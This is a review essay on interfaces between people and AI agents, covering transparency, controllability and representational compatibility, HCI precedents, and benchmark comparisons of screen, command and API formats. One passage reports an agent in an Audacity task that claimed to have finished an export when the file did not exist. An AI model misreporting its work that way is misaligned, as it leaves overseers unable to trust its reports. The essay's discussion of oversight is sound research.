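# Transparency, controllability and representational compatibility in interfaces between people and AI agents

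## The three properties and the ideas behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, files or applications. The agent and the person who gives it work interact through an interface, such as a terminal window, a code editor or a web browser. The interface determines what the agent can read and operate, what the person can see of its work, and how the person can redirect or stop it. Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied how people use interfaces for more than forty years. Research on how agents use them is much newer, and a design that works for people can fail for agents, or the reverse.

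*Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) illustrates the arrangement with a small bug fix. A user opens a terminal, the plain text window where programmers type commands, and asks the agent to fix the login bug. The agent reads the file that handles logins and reports that line 42 lacks a check for a missing user. It prints the two lines of code it proposes to add and asks whether to apply them. The user types "y". The agent then saves the file and runs the project's tests, and the screen shows that all 14 passed.

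Three properties of the interface matter in this exchange.

- **Representational compatibility** is the fit between the format in which an interface presents a task and the formats its users, human and AI, can read and act on reliably. The fit is close here. Source code is text, the language model inside the agent reads and writes text, and so does a programmer.
- **Transparency** is the degree to which a person can find out what an agent is doing, why, what it expects to happen and what it has done. The user could see which file the agent had read, what it took the fault to be, and the exact change before it happened. Whether any of the 14 tests tries to log in a missing user, the screen does not show.
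- **Controllability** is the degree to which a person can direct, interrupt, correct and undo an agent's work at an acceptable cost in effort. The user had an approval prompt, a pause in which the agent asks a person to allow or refuse a proposed action, and answering it cost one keystroke. Stopping the agent halfway, or restoring the old file a day later, would need other controls.

De Masi describes a triangle of person, agent and interface. The person has to observe, direct and oversee the agent, which in turn has to perceive the state of the interface, choose an action and carry it out reliably. These needs can conflict. When a screen is designed for people, an agent that works from screenshots has to identify which pixels make up the right button. An API (application programming interface, a set of commands through which one program operates another) may suit the agent perfectly but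 give the person nothing they can follow.

### Older ideas about people and machines

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps between a person and a computer system. The gulf of execution is the gap between what the person wants to do and the commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether the action worked. Norman also described both gulfs in a 1986 chapter, "Cognitive engineering".

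Their example of a gulf of evaluation is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the only meter shows the current level. The operator can work out the rate mentally, but only after watching the meter for a while. Displaying the rate would remove that work. The final line of the login exchange is similar to the level meter. The user wants people to be able to log in, but the screen shows a count of passed tests, and the user has to work out how much that count implies.

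Hutchins and colleagues also separate two kinds of distance a user has to cover. Semantic distance concerns whether the interface language can express what the person has in mind, and do so concisely. Articulatory distance concerns form. For example, moving a mouse resembles moving a cursor, but typing a command to move it does not. An agent has versions of both problems, since it has to turn an intended step into clicks or commands and then establish from the output whether the step succeeded.

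Direct manipulation is the classic way to narrow the gulfs for people. Shneiderman's *Direct Manipulation* (1983) gave it four principles. The object of interest stays visible. Pointing, dragging and labelled buttons replace complex syntax. Operations are quick, small and reversible, and their effects appear at once. A newcomer can start with a few commands and learn the rest in layers. Shneiderman's favourite example is a driver who turns the wheel, sees the scene change and corrects the turn. Typing "LEFT 30 DEGREES" and then another command to check the car's position would be a poor substitute, but Shneiderman thought much office software of the time worked that way.

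An agent disrupts this scheme because it may take dozens of steps before the person looks again. It is also unclear what should stay visible. *Instrumental Interaction* (2024), a handbook chapter, notes that the key publications on direct manipulation never define the "object of interest". Nobody needs the definition to use a word processor, but in the login job the object could be the file, the proposed change, the agent's plan or the login page itself. A display built around one of them may hide the others.

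The founders of direct manipulation also saw that pictures are not always better. Shneiderman cites experiments in which people who had a detailed flowchart understood, debugged and modified programs no better than people who had only the code. Hutchins and colleagues thought scripts were better for repetitive work and saw that graphical interfaces make it hard to distinguish one item from a whole class of items. Much of the work that people now give to agents is of this kind. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer, Johnson and Roberts observed that direct manipulation encourages people to think of a system as a tool, while natural-language interfaces encourage them to think of it as an assistant or coworker.

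Engineers who study automation began instead by asking how much of a job the machine should do. A well-known scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank has ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the idea by distinguishing four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the login job, the agent finds the file and diagnoses the fault without help, shares the choice of action with the user, and makes the edit automatically once the user agrees. A single level on the scale would not show these differences. Parasuraman and colleagues also insist that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. In the example,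 the user no longer hunts for bugs but reviews a repair they did not write.

In the 1990s, some researchers wanted better tools for direct manipulation, and others wanted automated "interface agents". *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining the two. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine may take the lead. The paper's test case was LookOut, a program that reads an incoming email, estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule something, and uses that estimate to decide whether to wait, ask or go ahead. If LookOut cannot identify the day of a meeting, it opens the calendar at a suitable week and leaves the user to finish. The rule it uses to choose between waiting, asking and going ahead is also relevant to approval prompts.

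That behaviour follows from one of Horvitz's twelve design factors, a preference for doing less but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. Other factors are that the user can easily start and stop the automation and refine its results, and that wrong guesses do little harm. Horvitz assumed that the machine would sometimes misjudge what a person wants, which is still a sound assumption about agents.

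### De Masi's case for the terminal

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of the code editor Cursor come from competing companies, yet all three centre on a running sequence of text. Even Cursor, a graphical program, contains a text channel. De Masi attributes this convergence to three properties: representational compatibility, transparency and low barriers to human participation. A terminal has these by default, but designers of any other interface must build them in.

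The argument for compatibility is that language models and terminals both take in and produce text. A tool call maps onto a shell command, its parameters onto the command's arguments, and the result comes back as text. A graphical-interface agent, which reads screenshots or descriptions of screen elements and acts by clicking and typing, must first work out what is on the screen and where. De Masi recommends giving such agents the structure behind the image, such as the accessibility tree, a description of buttons and fields that software for blind users also relies on. De Masi argues that compatibility with the agent is not enough, since a raw API is also highly compatible, and that the terminal's advantage is that the person can read the same text.

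On transparency, De Masi points out that one stream of text carries the user's instructions, the agent's explanations, the history of the work and the requests for approval. An explanation therefore appears beside the action it concerns rather than in a separate panel. Graphical interfaces could offer something similar through a lasting record of every click, notes laid over screen elements, and a plan the user can edit before the agent proceeds.

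Some lines in a terminal come from the action log, the surrounding software's record of tool calls, while others are the agent's own commentary. The two can look much alike, but only the log is independent of what the agent claims. De Masi does not discuss this complication.

Terminals used to lack one of the three properties, low barriers. To find every Python file larger than one megabyte, a user had to remember a command with flags such as "-size +1M" and "-exec". Now the user can ask in plain English. De Masi concludes that the gulf of execution collapses, because users state what they want and the agent works out how to do it.

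That seems right about issuing the request, but the gulf of evaluation remains. To answer the login prompt well, the user must know what the two new lines do, and whether returning nothing is the right response to a missing user or hides a fault elsewhere. Hutchins and colleagues had already warned against equating directness with ease of use, because the task itself would still be difficult even if the interface became invisible. De Masi accepts a version of the point, writing that oversight becomes difficult when the user does not fully understand the application the agent operates.

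Another example in the paper shows the three properties working together. A user asks for input validation on a web form. The agent proposes to check the email format, check password strength and update the tests. The user drops the password check and adds a rule that usernames must be unique, and the agent revises its plan before changing any code. This exchange is mixed initiative in text, with the command prompt marking whose turn it is. The user needs to be able to see the plan, understand it and change it easily.

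*Terminal Is All You Need* is a short workshop paper, presented as a poster at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. It reports no experiment and infers causes from which tools became popular. De Masi says at the outset that popularity does not prove command lines inherently superior, but then treats the effectiveness of terminal agents as already demonstrated and needing only an explanation. De Masi cites a study of more than 129,000 GitHub projects that estimated the adoption of coding agents at between 15% and 23%. This is evidence that agents are spreading among programmers, but it does not show that the interface is the reason.

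Other explanations fit the same facts. Programmers already had terminals open, source code is text whatever window it appears in, and software can be checked with automated tests, which many kinds of work lack. Programmers' comfort with terminals could also come partly from practice. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" and finds that their fingers have typed "dw". The editor feels completely direct to that user, but the feeling comes from long practice rather than from the editor itself.

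The measurements De Masi cites for compatibility are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two of them compare one text format with another: purpose-built text commands with the ordinary Linux shell, and executable Python with a structured data format. They show that the design of a text interface affects an agent's success, but they cannot show that text works better than graphics. The scores for graphical-interface agents measure how often agents finish tasks, not how well people supervise them. De Masi calls for a controlled comparison and for validation outside software development, and grants that spatial, visual and multimedia work will need more than text. The three properties are best read as hypotheses that draw on well-regarded earlier ideas.

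### Coactive design

A robotics framework leads to similar requirements through different reasoning, and its developers did build something with it. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) object to the habit of dividing a task into parts and assigning each to a person or a machine, because they think this neglects the work the two do jointly. They design around interdependence, meaning the relationships through which parties manage what they need, or could usefully get, from one another. Some dependencies are hard, such as a robot's need for help with a load it cannot lift. Others are soft, such as a warning that it has started to rain. They suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies.

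Such relationships depend on observability, predictability and directability. Observability means that each party shares the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the team, task and environment, and that the others can interpret them. Predictability means that each party acts regularly enough for others to rely on its actions when planning their own. Directability means that each party can direct the others and take direction from them, through commands or subtler means such as suggestions and warnings. All three apply in both directions, so the machine also needs to observe and anticipate the person. The aim is to have enough of each, and Johnson and colleagues note that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

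The requirements overlap with ten challenges for making automation a "team player" that Gary Klein and colleagues published in 2004. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (Stefik, 2024) lists the challenges and adds that Klein's group did not advocate building human-like collaborators. Some researchers prefer to call a robot a tool rather than a collaborator. Designers don't need to settle this dispute, because people also need to see, anticipate and steer what a powerful tool does.

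To derive requirements, a designer breaks a task into subtasks, lists what each demands, and records who could perform it and who could support the performer. For example, a robot may avoid obstacles well but not always be able to tell whether one is passable. A person can help only if they can see the obstacle (observability), the robot reliably asks before it proceeds (predictability), and the answer changes what the robot does (directability). In Johnson and colleagues' example system, the robot sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer. The approval prompt in the login exchange has almost the same structure.

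Johnson's team applied the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with at least half a second of delay. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of actions and replaying it. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grasp and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it.

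The team then made the script advance step by step and displayed each action before it happened. The operator could now anticipate problems but could only abort and write a new script. In the final version, the operator could also modify, repeat or skip a step. During the five competition runs of the hose task, the team used 50 scripts, half of which ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused the scripts nine times and made seven corrections per run. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time.

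The middle version is the most instructive for agent interfaces. It was quite transparent but still did not work, because seeing an error helps little if the only possible response is to throw the work away.

The team won the competition with 52 of 60 possible points, against 39 for the runner-up among 26 qualifying teams. This is weak evidence that the method caused the win, because the teams also differed in their walking software, their operators and much else, and the people reporting the success had developed the method. They acknowledge that a creative designer could have arrived at the same features without it. The sequence of scripts is better evidence because one team changed one part of its own system and observed the results, although this was development work and not a controlled experiment. It also involved a trained operator attending to a single robot, whereas someone running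 several coding agents in the background cannot give each one that much attention.

### How the two frameworks map onto the three properties

| Property | De Masi | Johnson and colleagues | Login exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational compatibility | Representational compatibility | No separate requirement; observability presupposes signals that the other party can interpret | Request, code change and test result are all text |
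| Transparency | Transparency of the medium | Observability and predictability | The user sees the diagnosis, and the change before it happens |
| Controllability | Low barriers to participation, together with approval gates and turn-taking | Directability | One approval prompt |

Coactive design fits these properties imperfectly. Predictability depends partly on disclosure, since an interface can display the agent's next step, but an agent that behaves differently on every run stays hard to predict however much it discloses. Coactive design also covers what the machine knows about the person, such as LookOut's guesses about its user, whereas transparency and controllability concern what the person can know and do.

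Low barriers and controllability are the least closely matched. An approval prompt gives everyone who sees it the same formal power, but people differ greatly in how well they can use it. A programmer who knows the login code can refuse the two-line change for a good reason, while the owner of a small online shop can type "y" or "n" but has little basis for choosing. Low barriers therefore determine who can exercise control, which is why the definition of controllability includes the effort required. De Masi similarly recommends showing technical detail on request and providing ways to pause, redirect or undo the agent's actions that require no expertise in the underlying application.

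The robot operators' use of their controls supports this. Positioning a robot's arm joint by joint is laborious, so Johnson's team added a virtual arm that the operator could drag into place and that turned red when the real arm could not reach the position. Operators used it for 99% of arm commands in the hose task. They used joint-by-joint control, which the team had kept, for the remaining 1%, and without those commands the team would have failed three of the five runs.

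## What the agent sees and operates: text commands, APIs and screens

Like Johnson's robot operators, an agent can often do the same thing in more than one way. People operate most desktop programs through menus and buttons, but many programs also supply an accessibility tree, accept typed commands, or keep their work in files that a script can change. If De Masi is right about representational compatibility, agents should do better with the text formats. Several research groups have run the same tasks through more than one format, so this prediction can be checked.

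### Renaming an audio track in four formats

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task much like renaming a track from "Audio Track" to "Drums" in Audacity, a free audio editor, and saving the project.

In the screenshot format, the surrounding software takes a picture of the screen and passes it to the model. The model has to recognise the track's control panel, find the small arrow beside the name, and write out the arrow's coordinates. The software clicks there and takes a new picture, which shows an open menu. The model picks out "Name...", and the cycle repeats for the text box, the Enter key and Ctrl+S. A click can land on the neighbouring track, and the agent can search the wrong menu or stop too soon. In another Audacity task, an agent placed three labels correctly, went through the export dialog and reported that it had finished, but the exported file did not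 exist.

An agent that receives a description of the screen's elements does not need coordinates to select them. The accessibility tree lists each control with its role, name, value, state and supported operations, so the agent can ask for a particular button by reference. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several limitations of this approach. Applications choose what to expose, and content that a program draws for itself may have no entry at all. Controls can share a name, as when a project has three new tracks all called "Audio Track", and a control can disappear and come back as a new object between two steps. On Linux, the accessibility service reports that it pressed a button, but this does not establish that the press had the intended effect, such as changing a track's name.

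With an application command, somebody has already done most of the translation. To rename a track, for example, the agent looks up the command and supplies the track's number and new name. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, note that the receiving program can also check and record such a call. But the command has to exist and behave as its documentation promises. The screen also fills in details that a command leaves open. Zhou and colleagues asked agents to add a sphere to a drawing in FreeCAD, a design program, and label it "Planet". If the agent had used the screen, FreeCAD would have named the object "Sphere" internally. An agent working by command named it "Planet" internally as well, and every check on the sphere failed. The instruction never mentioned an internal name, so a person might have accepted the result.

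With free code, the agent doesn't need a ready-made command. It writes a short script that opens the project file, finds the old name, replaces it and saves. It has to know how the file stores names, and Audacity does nothing to stop a bad edit. If Audacity already has the project open, its window may keep showing the old name. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *CUA-Universe* when they let agents use both the screen and commands on the same files, and had to add software that refreshes the window after an outside edit.

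### The early case for text

The first measurements favoured text, and De Masi cites three of them. SWE-agent, a 2024 system for repairing software, gave a language model commands designed for it to find, view and edit code, with feedback written for a model to read. Its developers called this an agent-computer interface. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems from GitHub, SWE-agent's success rate was 10.7 percentage points higher than that of an agent using the ordinary Linux shell.

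CodeAct, also from 2024, had agents act by writing Python instead of JSON, a structured format in which each call names a function and its arguments. Success rates rose by up to 20%, probably because code can express more in a single action. To rename twelve tracks, for example, an agent can write one loop instead of JSON calls that name each track in turn.

The third measurement suggested that agents were very poor at operating screens. On OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%.

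Zhu and Cai conclude from SWE-agent that any such score belongs to a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (the surrounding software that supplies instructions, tools and retries), E is the environment, and U is the user or institution that delegates the work. SWE-agent changed the harness but kept the same model, and the score changed. A low score for agents using screens in 2024 could therefore reflect the screen format, the models of the time or the software around them.

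Much of it evidently reflected the models and their training. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the benchmark team's official results, ranked Intelligence-Indeed Agent first on 7 August 2026, with 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in a single run from the screen alone, without an accessibility tree or any code. Both scores are well above the human figure, but that figure comes from the benchmark's original version.

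*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) reports that two years ago, agents needed numbered marks drawn over the buttons on a screen, or a second model to locate the buttons, whereas today one general model writes the click coordinates as ordinary text. It attributes this change to training on large sets of labelled screenshots, practice environments for reinforcement learning, and faster interaction.

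Long tasks remain hard for agents. OSWorld 2.0 consists of longer workflows, some in specialised professional software. In Wang and colleagues' results on the full set, the best system completed 35.19% of tasks in full.

### The same tasks by screen and by command

Leaderboard entries differ in more than interface format, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the format's effect. Zhou and colleagues tried to isolate it by giving graphical-interface agents and command-line agents the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 programs, with identical wording, starting files and automatic checks. Graphical-interface agents could only click and type. Command-line agents could inspect files but had to make every change through CLI-Anything, a project that packages desktop programs as sets of commands. They were told not to script around missing commands. An agent passed a task only if the result met every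 check.

The best agent using the screen, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 48.2%. This comparison probably understates the screen's advantage, because GPT-5.5 is the stronger model and was not tested through the screen. Three models were tested both ways, and each had a pass rate 24 to 35 percentage points higher through the screen.

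The researchers then read 80 failed runs from each of the two leading agents and assigned each run a main cause. Commands that were missing or did not work as documented were the main cause of 93.8% of the command-line failures. In 61.3% of the screen failures, the agent carried out a procedure incorrectly, such as by doing steps in the wrong order or skipping a confirmation. In the other 38.7%, it could not navigate to the right control.

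To test the diagnosis for commands, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair the command sets. The original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks, and the repaired ones could satisfy all of them. The pass rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, well above the best screen result, though about three tasks in ten still failed. Because the repair used the code of the checks themselves, they treat 69.3% as an upper bound and not as what a user would get. Success rose from 22.4% to 81.6% in note-taking and reference programs but stayed at 35.3% in browser tasks, compared with 88.2% through the screen.

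When GPT-5.4 was given the procedure for 176 on-screen tasks, including menu paths and dialog buttons, its pass rate went from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one extra task, and its average time fell by a fifth. So not knowing the steps explains few of its failures. The agent still had to find each control, keep track of what it had done and get through a long sequence without a mistake. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system. All the command-line agents completed it by adding labelled shapes directly, while all the graphical-interface agents failed, some because they ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

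Two features of the design favour the screen. The tasks began as step-by-step screen instructions, and although the researchers rewrote them in neutral terms, some checks still assume the screen's defaults, as with the FreeCAD sphere. The design also bans scripting, which matters more because a programmer's agent would normally write a script.

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared screen and command-line use on 343 tasks from 14 programs that they judged suitable for commands. The command-line agent could use Bash (a common Linux shell) and Python as well as CLI-Anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of the tasks through the screen and 67.2% by command, but took 622 seconds per task through the screen and 141 by command.

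The two studies can be roughly compared because they share four researchers and Zhou and colleagues built their tasks from the OpenComputer collection. Sonnet 4.6 scored lower in Zhou and colleagues' study than in OpenComputer, by 24 points through the screen and 42 points by command. The drop through the screen suggests that their tasks were harder. The scripting ban is the obvious possible explanation for the additional 18-point drop by command, although the choice of programs in OpenComputer may also have contributed.

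A good set of commands can reverse the result. *PPT-Eval* (2026) tests agents on PowerPoint tasks. Its graphical-interface agents did much worse than a command-line agent that ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's own presentation skill, a package of instructions and tools, even though the screen gave access to more of PowerPoint's features. However, the models were older than those in the other comparisons, and agents' ability to use screens has improved quickly.

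### Phones, and tasks that suit commands

On phones, the largest gap between command-line and graphical-interface agents favours the command line, but the test was designed to look for such a gap. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 45 kinds of task that are awkward to do on a touchscreen. Some apply one change to many items, such as deleting every installer file in a folder. Others filter or add up records, combine information from several apps ("did anyone text me during my meetings yesterday?"), or ask about settings that no app displays in one place. Command-line agents completed 60.7% to 68.9% of these tasks, and graphical-interface agents completed 22.2% to 33.3%.

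The researchers had confirmed that each task could be solved with text commands. The agents also ran different models. One command-line agent used Claude Opus 4.7, for example, while the graphical-interface agents used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The gap therefore reflects the choice of tasks and the strength of the models as well as the format.

On AndroidWorld, an established benchmark of everyday phone tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model, completed 71.8% of tasks using commands. The best graphical-interface agent that Gu and colleagues could rerun, a much smaller model trained to use phone screens, completed 69.3%. The researchers found no way to complete 13 of the 116 tasks by command, because these involved work such as transcribing a photographed receipt, drawing freehand or recording sound.

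The 45 tasks are still useful evidence because people do want to clear out folders and total their spending. They show that a screen designed for tapping one item at a time limits an agent much as it limits a person.

### When both formats offer the same operations

Aggarwal and Welleck removed the difference in coverage by building software that an agent could operate through either a screen or a text API with the same underlying operations. The software was for four research competitions, which involved following directions through a 3D scene, finding a destination by questioning a guide, marking the part of a 3D scan that a person would touch, and tracking described objects in a video. The model and task inputs were also the same. Scores for the two formats were within four points of each other, with the screen ahead in two competitions and the API ahead in the other two.

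This comparison best isolates the effect of format, but it is unusual because the work is spatial and visual and the researchers designed the screens for these tasks. A cluttered commercial program could produce a wider gap.

Aggarwal and Welleck cite two further studies in support. Their earlier *Programming with Pixels* (2025) tests graphical-interface agents on 15 kinds of software engineering in a code editor. The agents could perform a wide variety of tasks with general screen controls, but they made poor use of the editor's own tools. Aggarwal and Welleck say the gap between working through the screen alone and working with an API has narrowed across generations of Claude. For the other study, NeoCognition's ApprenticeBench (2026), they report that the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through APIs, but they give no figures.

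The table lists the cases in which one model did the same tasks both ways. Scores are out of 100, but the studies use different measures, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Study and tasks | Model | Screen | Commands or API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 440 desktop tasks, scripting barred | GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Same tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1 | 25.2 |
| Same tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9 | 24.3 |
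| Wei and colleagues, 343 desktop tasks, scripting allowed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0 | 67.2 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, following directions | Gemini Flash | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| Questioning a guide | Gemini Flash | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| Marking a 3D scan | Gemini Flash | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| Tracking objects in video | Gemini Flash | 94.6 | 95.8 |

### Combining the formats

An agent can use more than one format. Shi and colleagues ran six models on 244 OSWorld tasks, first with the screen alone and then with commands added. Five models gained between 0.8 and 3.3 percentage points. The sixth, a small model they had trained on nearly 5,000 recorded runs mixing clicks and commands, rose from 23.4% to 40.2%. Small models, at least, seem to benefit little from access to commands until they have been trained to recognize when to use them.

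GPT-5.5 gained only 1.2 points, though probably not because it lacked skill with commands. The same researchers wrote 160 tasks meant to require both formats. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on them, 0.77 out of 1, and used commands for every recorded action. Perhaps it could already use the screen to do most of what commands made possible on OSWorld. The comparison also left out operating-system tasks and tasks spanning several programs, where commands might have helped more.

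When an agent mixes formats, an action in one can invalidate what it learned through another. For example, if the agent takes a screenshot of Audacity and then opens the renaming dialog through the accessibility tree, the dialog may cover the spot where the agent planned to click. Hybrid Computer Use, the interface that Wang and colleagues built at Microsoft, offers code, accessibility data and the screen together and checks for such changes. Before a click, it compares the current window arrangement with the one in the last screenshot. If they differ, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. Before an accessibility action, it confirms that the control is still the same object, and it does not substitute another with a similar name.

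The interface also lets an agent send several steps at once, including an instruction to wait for an event such as a dialog opening. It then returns a list of what changed, so the agent often doesn't need to check the screen again.

Wang and colleagues compared Hybrid Computer Use with CUA Driver, an open-source interface, on the original OSWorld. Across four models, Hybrid Computer Use scored 6.48 points higher on average, with 17% fewer steps and 30% lower cost. Both interfaces offer accessibility data and screen control, and the agents had the same coding tools in both conditions, so the gain must come from how the interface presents and checks actions. A written guide to using the interface also cut the share of accessibility and screen calls rejected for malformed arguments from 17.37% to 1.36%.

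Models differed in how they divided their work among the same three formats. Within a task, agents often used screenshots to look and accessibility data to act. This gives some support to De Masi's advice to offer agents the structure behind the image, but only as an addition to the image.

### Coverage, speed and cost

For strong models, translating pixels into actions is no longer, in general, the primary bottleneck in operating graphical interfaces. Results were close when both formats offered the same operations. Large gaps appeared when one format lacked something the task required, such as a working command for Audacity labels or a way to total expenses by tapping. De Masi calls the translation from pixels into actions the primary bottleneck, which was a reasonable reading of the early OSWorld scores.

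Compatibility depends as much on the particular agent as on the format. Screens have changed little since 2024, yet they now suit the best models far better, because developers trained the models to use them. Some models, however, still need help with text commands. Gu and colleagues added four ready-made commands to the plain shell on AndroidWorld, for jobs such as searching files and querying databases. GPT-5.3 Codex improved by 11.8 points in one harness and 14.3 in another, while none of the other three models changed by more than 1.4 points. Part of the benefit came from handling punctuation. The shell can treat a quotation mark inside a piece of text as an instruction, and the ready-made commands deal with that automatically. SWE-agent also gained from purpose-built commands, but here only one of the four models benefited much.

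The clearest advantage of commands is still speed. In OpenComputer, Sonnet 4.6 took less than a quarter as long with commands as with the screen. However, such averages include failed runs, so an agent that gives up early looks fast. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only tasks that a model solved both with the screen alone and with commands available. On those tasks, using the screen alone took 1.1 to 2.6 times as many steps, depending on the model.

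Cost savings are less dependable. Across all 244 tasks, four of the six models used more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) when they had commands. On jointly solved tasks, all but one model used fewer. Commands seem to save money when they work, but failed attempts can offset the savings.

De Masi's premise that successful tools have converged on text is based on tools for programmers. Gu and colleagues report that the dominant approach on phones is for the agent to read the screen and tap, and they present commands as the neglected alternative. Neither pattern shows which format works better. Zhu and Cai treat a product's availability as evidence that its interface has been deployed, not that the interface is reliable.

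## Representations that people and agents can both work on

A format that works well for an agent can be hard for the person supervising it to understand. *Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP* (Li and Jiang, 2026) describes a program in which a teacher and an AI agent plan a school project as a diagram of cards joined by arrows. To draw an arrow, the agent issues a call with the two cards' identifiers and a label, such as `create_edge("n14", "n3", "measures")`. Software can execute this call unambiguously, but a teacher would have to look up n14 and n3 to understand it. The teacher's screen shows the same change as an arrow labelled "measures" from a card called "Peer assessment" to one called "Community survey".

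For the teacher, the call is distant in both senses that Hutchins and colleagues described. The semantic distance, which concerns meaning, is large because the teacher means that students' feedback on each other will show how well they did the survey, but the call refers to numbered objects. The articulatory distance, which concerns form, is large because the call is a string of quoted codes, which doesn't look like a connection the way an arrow does. An interface can reduce one distance without reducing the other. In a chat window, the teacher can write "use peer assessment to measure the survey", which is close to the intended meaning but looks no more like a link than the code did.

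The best format also depends on the question. In *Cognitive Fit* (1991), Iris Vessey tried to explain why experiments comparing graphs with tables kept producing contradictory results. She argued that people solve a problem better when the display emphasises the kind of information the task requires. Graphs suit spatial tasks, such as seeing whether spending rose faster after June, while tables suit symbolic tasks, such as finding the exact amount spent in August.

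Supervising an agent often involves both kinds of task. When an agent redesigns a web page, the finished page best shows whether the menu covers the logo, while a line-by-line comparison of the code best shows whether the agent also changed the payment form. A single display is unlikely to suit both checks. CoMAP keeps the diagram for planning and lets the teacher export it as an ordinary written lesson plan.

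### Three meanings of compatibility

Researchers use "compatibility" and related words for at least three things. One is a shared artefact, meaning a document, plan, diagram or piece of code that the person and the agent can both read and change. Another is representational alignment, the degree to which the person's and the agent's internal concepts are similar. A third is whether, after a model update, an agent still behaves as its users have learned to expect.

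A person and an agent can work on the same representation without having the same concepts. For example, an email assistant and its user can move the same messages in a shared mailbox even if the assistant treats "archive" and "delete" as nearly equivalent and the user does not. An assistant whose concepts match the user's today may also start to misfile a kind of message it used to handle well after an update. Evidence that a shared diagram helps people therefore does not show whether an agent should have humanlike concepts.

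### Working on a shared artefact

Jeffrey Heer's slides *Agency+Automation* (2018) describe one version of this idea for data cleaning. Traditionally, an analyst writes a script to transform the data, tests it on a small sample and inspects the output. In what Heer calls predictive interaction, the analyst instead highlights something in a view of the data, an algorithm predicts which transformations the analyst might want, and the analyst uses previews to choose, adjust and confirm one. An analyst who highlights the area code in one phone number might see a preview of a new column containing every area code.

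In Heer's scheme, the analyst and the algorithm share a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of work. The algorithm proposes statements in it, and the analyst sees what each would do to the data. Heer developed the argument in a 2019 article, with further examples from charting and translation.

Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2023), in *DirectGPT*, tested a related design for editing with a language model. Their program keeps the text, code or drawing in a fixed place on the screen. A user can select part of it and type a short instruction, such as "synonym", that applies only to the selection. A user can also drag an object into the instruction. For example, to draw a flower's stem, a user types "draw a black line from here to there", then drops a petal onto "here" and a point on the canvas onto "there". Each instruction becomes a button that the user can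 apply to other objects, and an undo button reverses the last operation.

Twelve people used DirectGPT and a replica of ChatGPT for 288 short editing tasks in total. Both interfaces ran GPT-3.5 Turbo. On average, people took 56 seconds and wrote 1.9 prompts per task with DirectGPT, compared with 117 seconds and 3.7 prompts with the ChatGPT replica. They reached the three-minute time limit in 8% of tasks with DirectGPT and 35% with the replica.

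Much of this gain probably came from limiting what the model could change. When a user selects a phrase, the software has the model rewrite only that phrase and pastes the result back, so the rest of the text stays the same. The chat interface returned the whole text, and participants then had to check that nothing else had changed, which one called "basically impossible". Selecting a phrase therefore reduced checking as well as helping users express their request.

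DirectGPT raised participants' ratings of how close they had come to the target, on a five-point scale, by 1.58 points for prose and 1.17 for drawings, but by only 0.10 for code, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants explained that code is easy to refer to in words. One mentioned "the first inner for loop", whereas another found it horrible to describe a place in a long text by paragraph, sentence and occurrence. Code has names and a visible structure, so a typed request already covers most of the semantic distance. This matters when generalising from coding agents, because De Masi's case for the terminal is based on work in which people have the least need to point.

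There are reasons for caution about the size of the effect. Three of the four tasks in each category called for local edits, which suit selection. For changes to a whole document, every participant just typed. Masson and colleagues also note that typing "all red circles" can be easier than selecting each one. All the participants had programmed and used ChatGPT before. The model was weak by present standards, and when asked to remove the nose from a smiley face, it often removed the eyes too. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but the user of a chat interface would still have to check for them. Finally, these were single edits, and a person has less opportunity to point at each change when an agent makes forty in a row.

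### Translating the agent's work back into words

Sometimes a person cannot work with what an agent produces. Many spreadsheet users cannot read Python, so when a model answers their questions by writing Python, they can judge only the result. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) presents a spreadsheet tool that translates the code back into plain-language steps, which the user can edit and resubmit.

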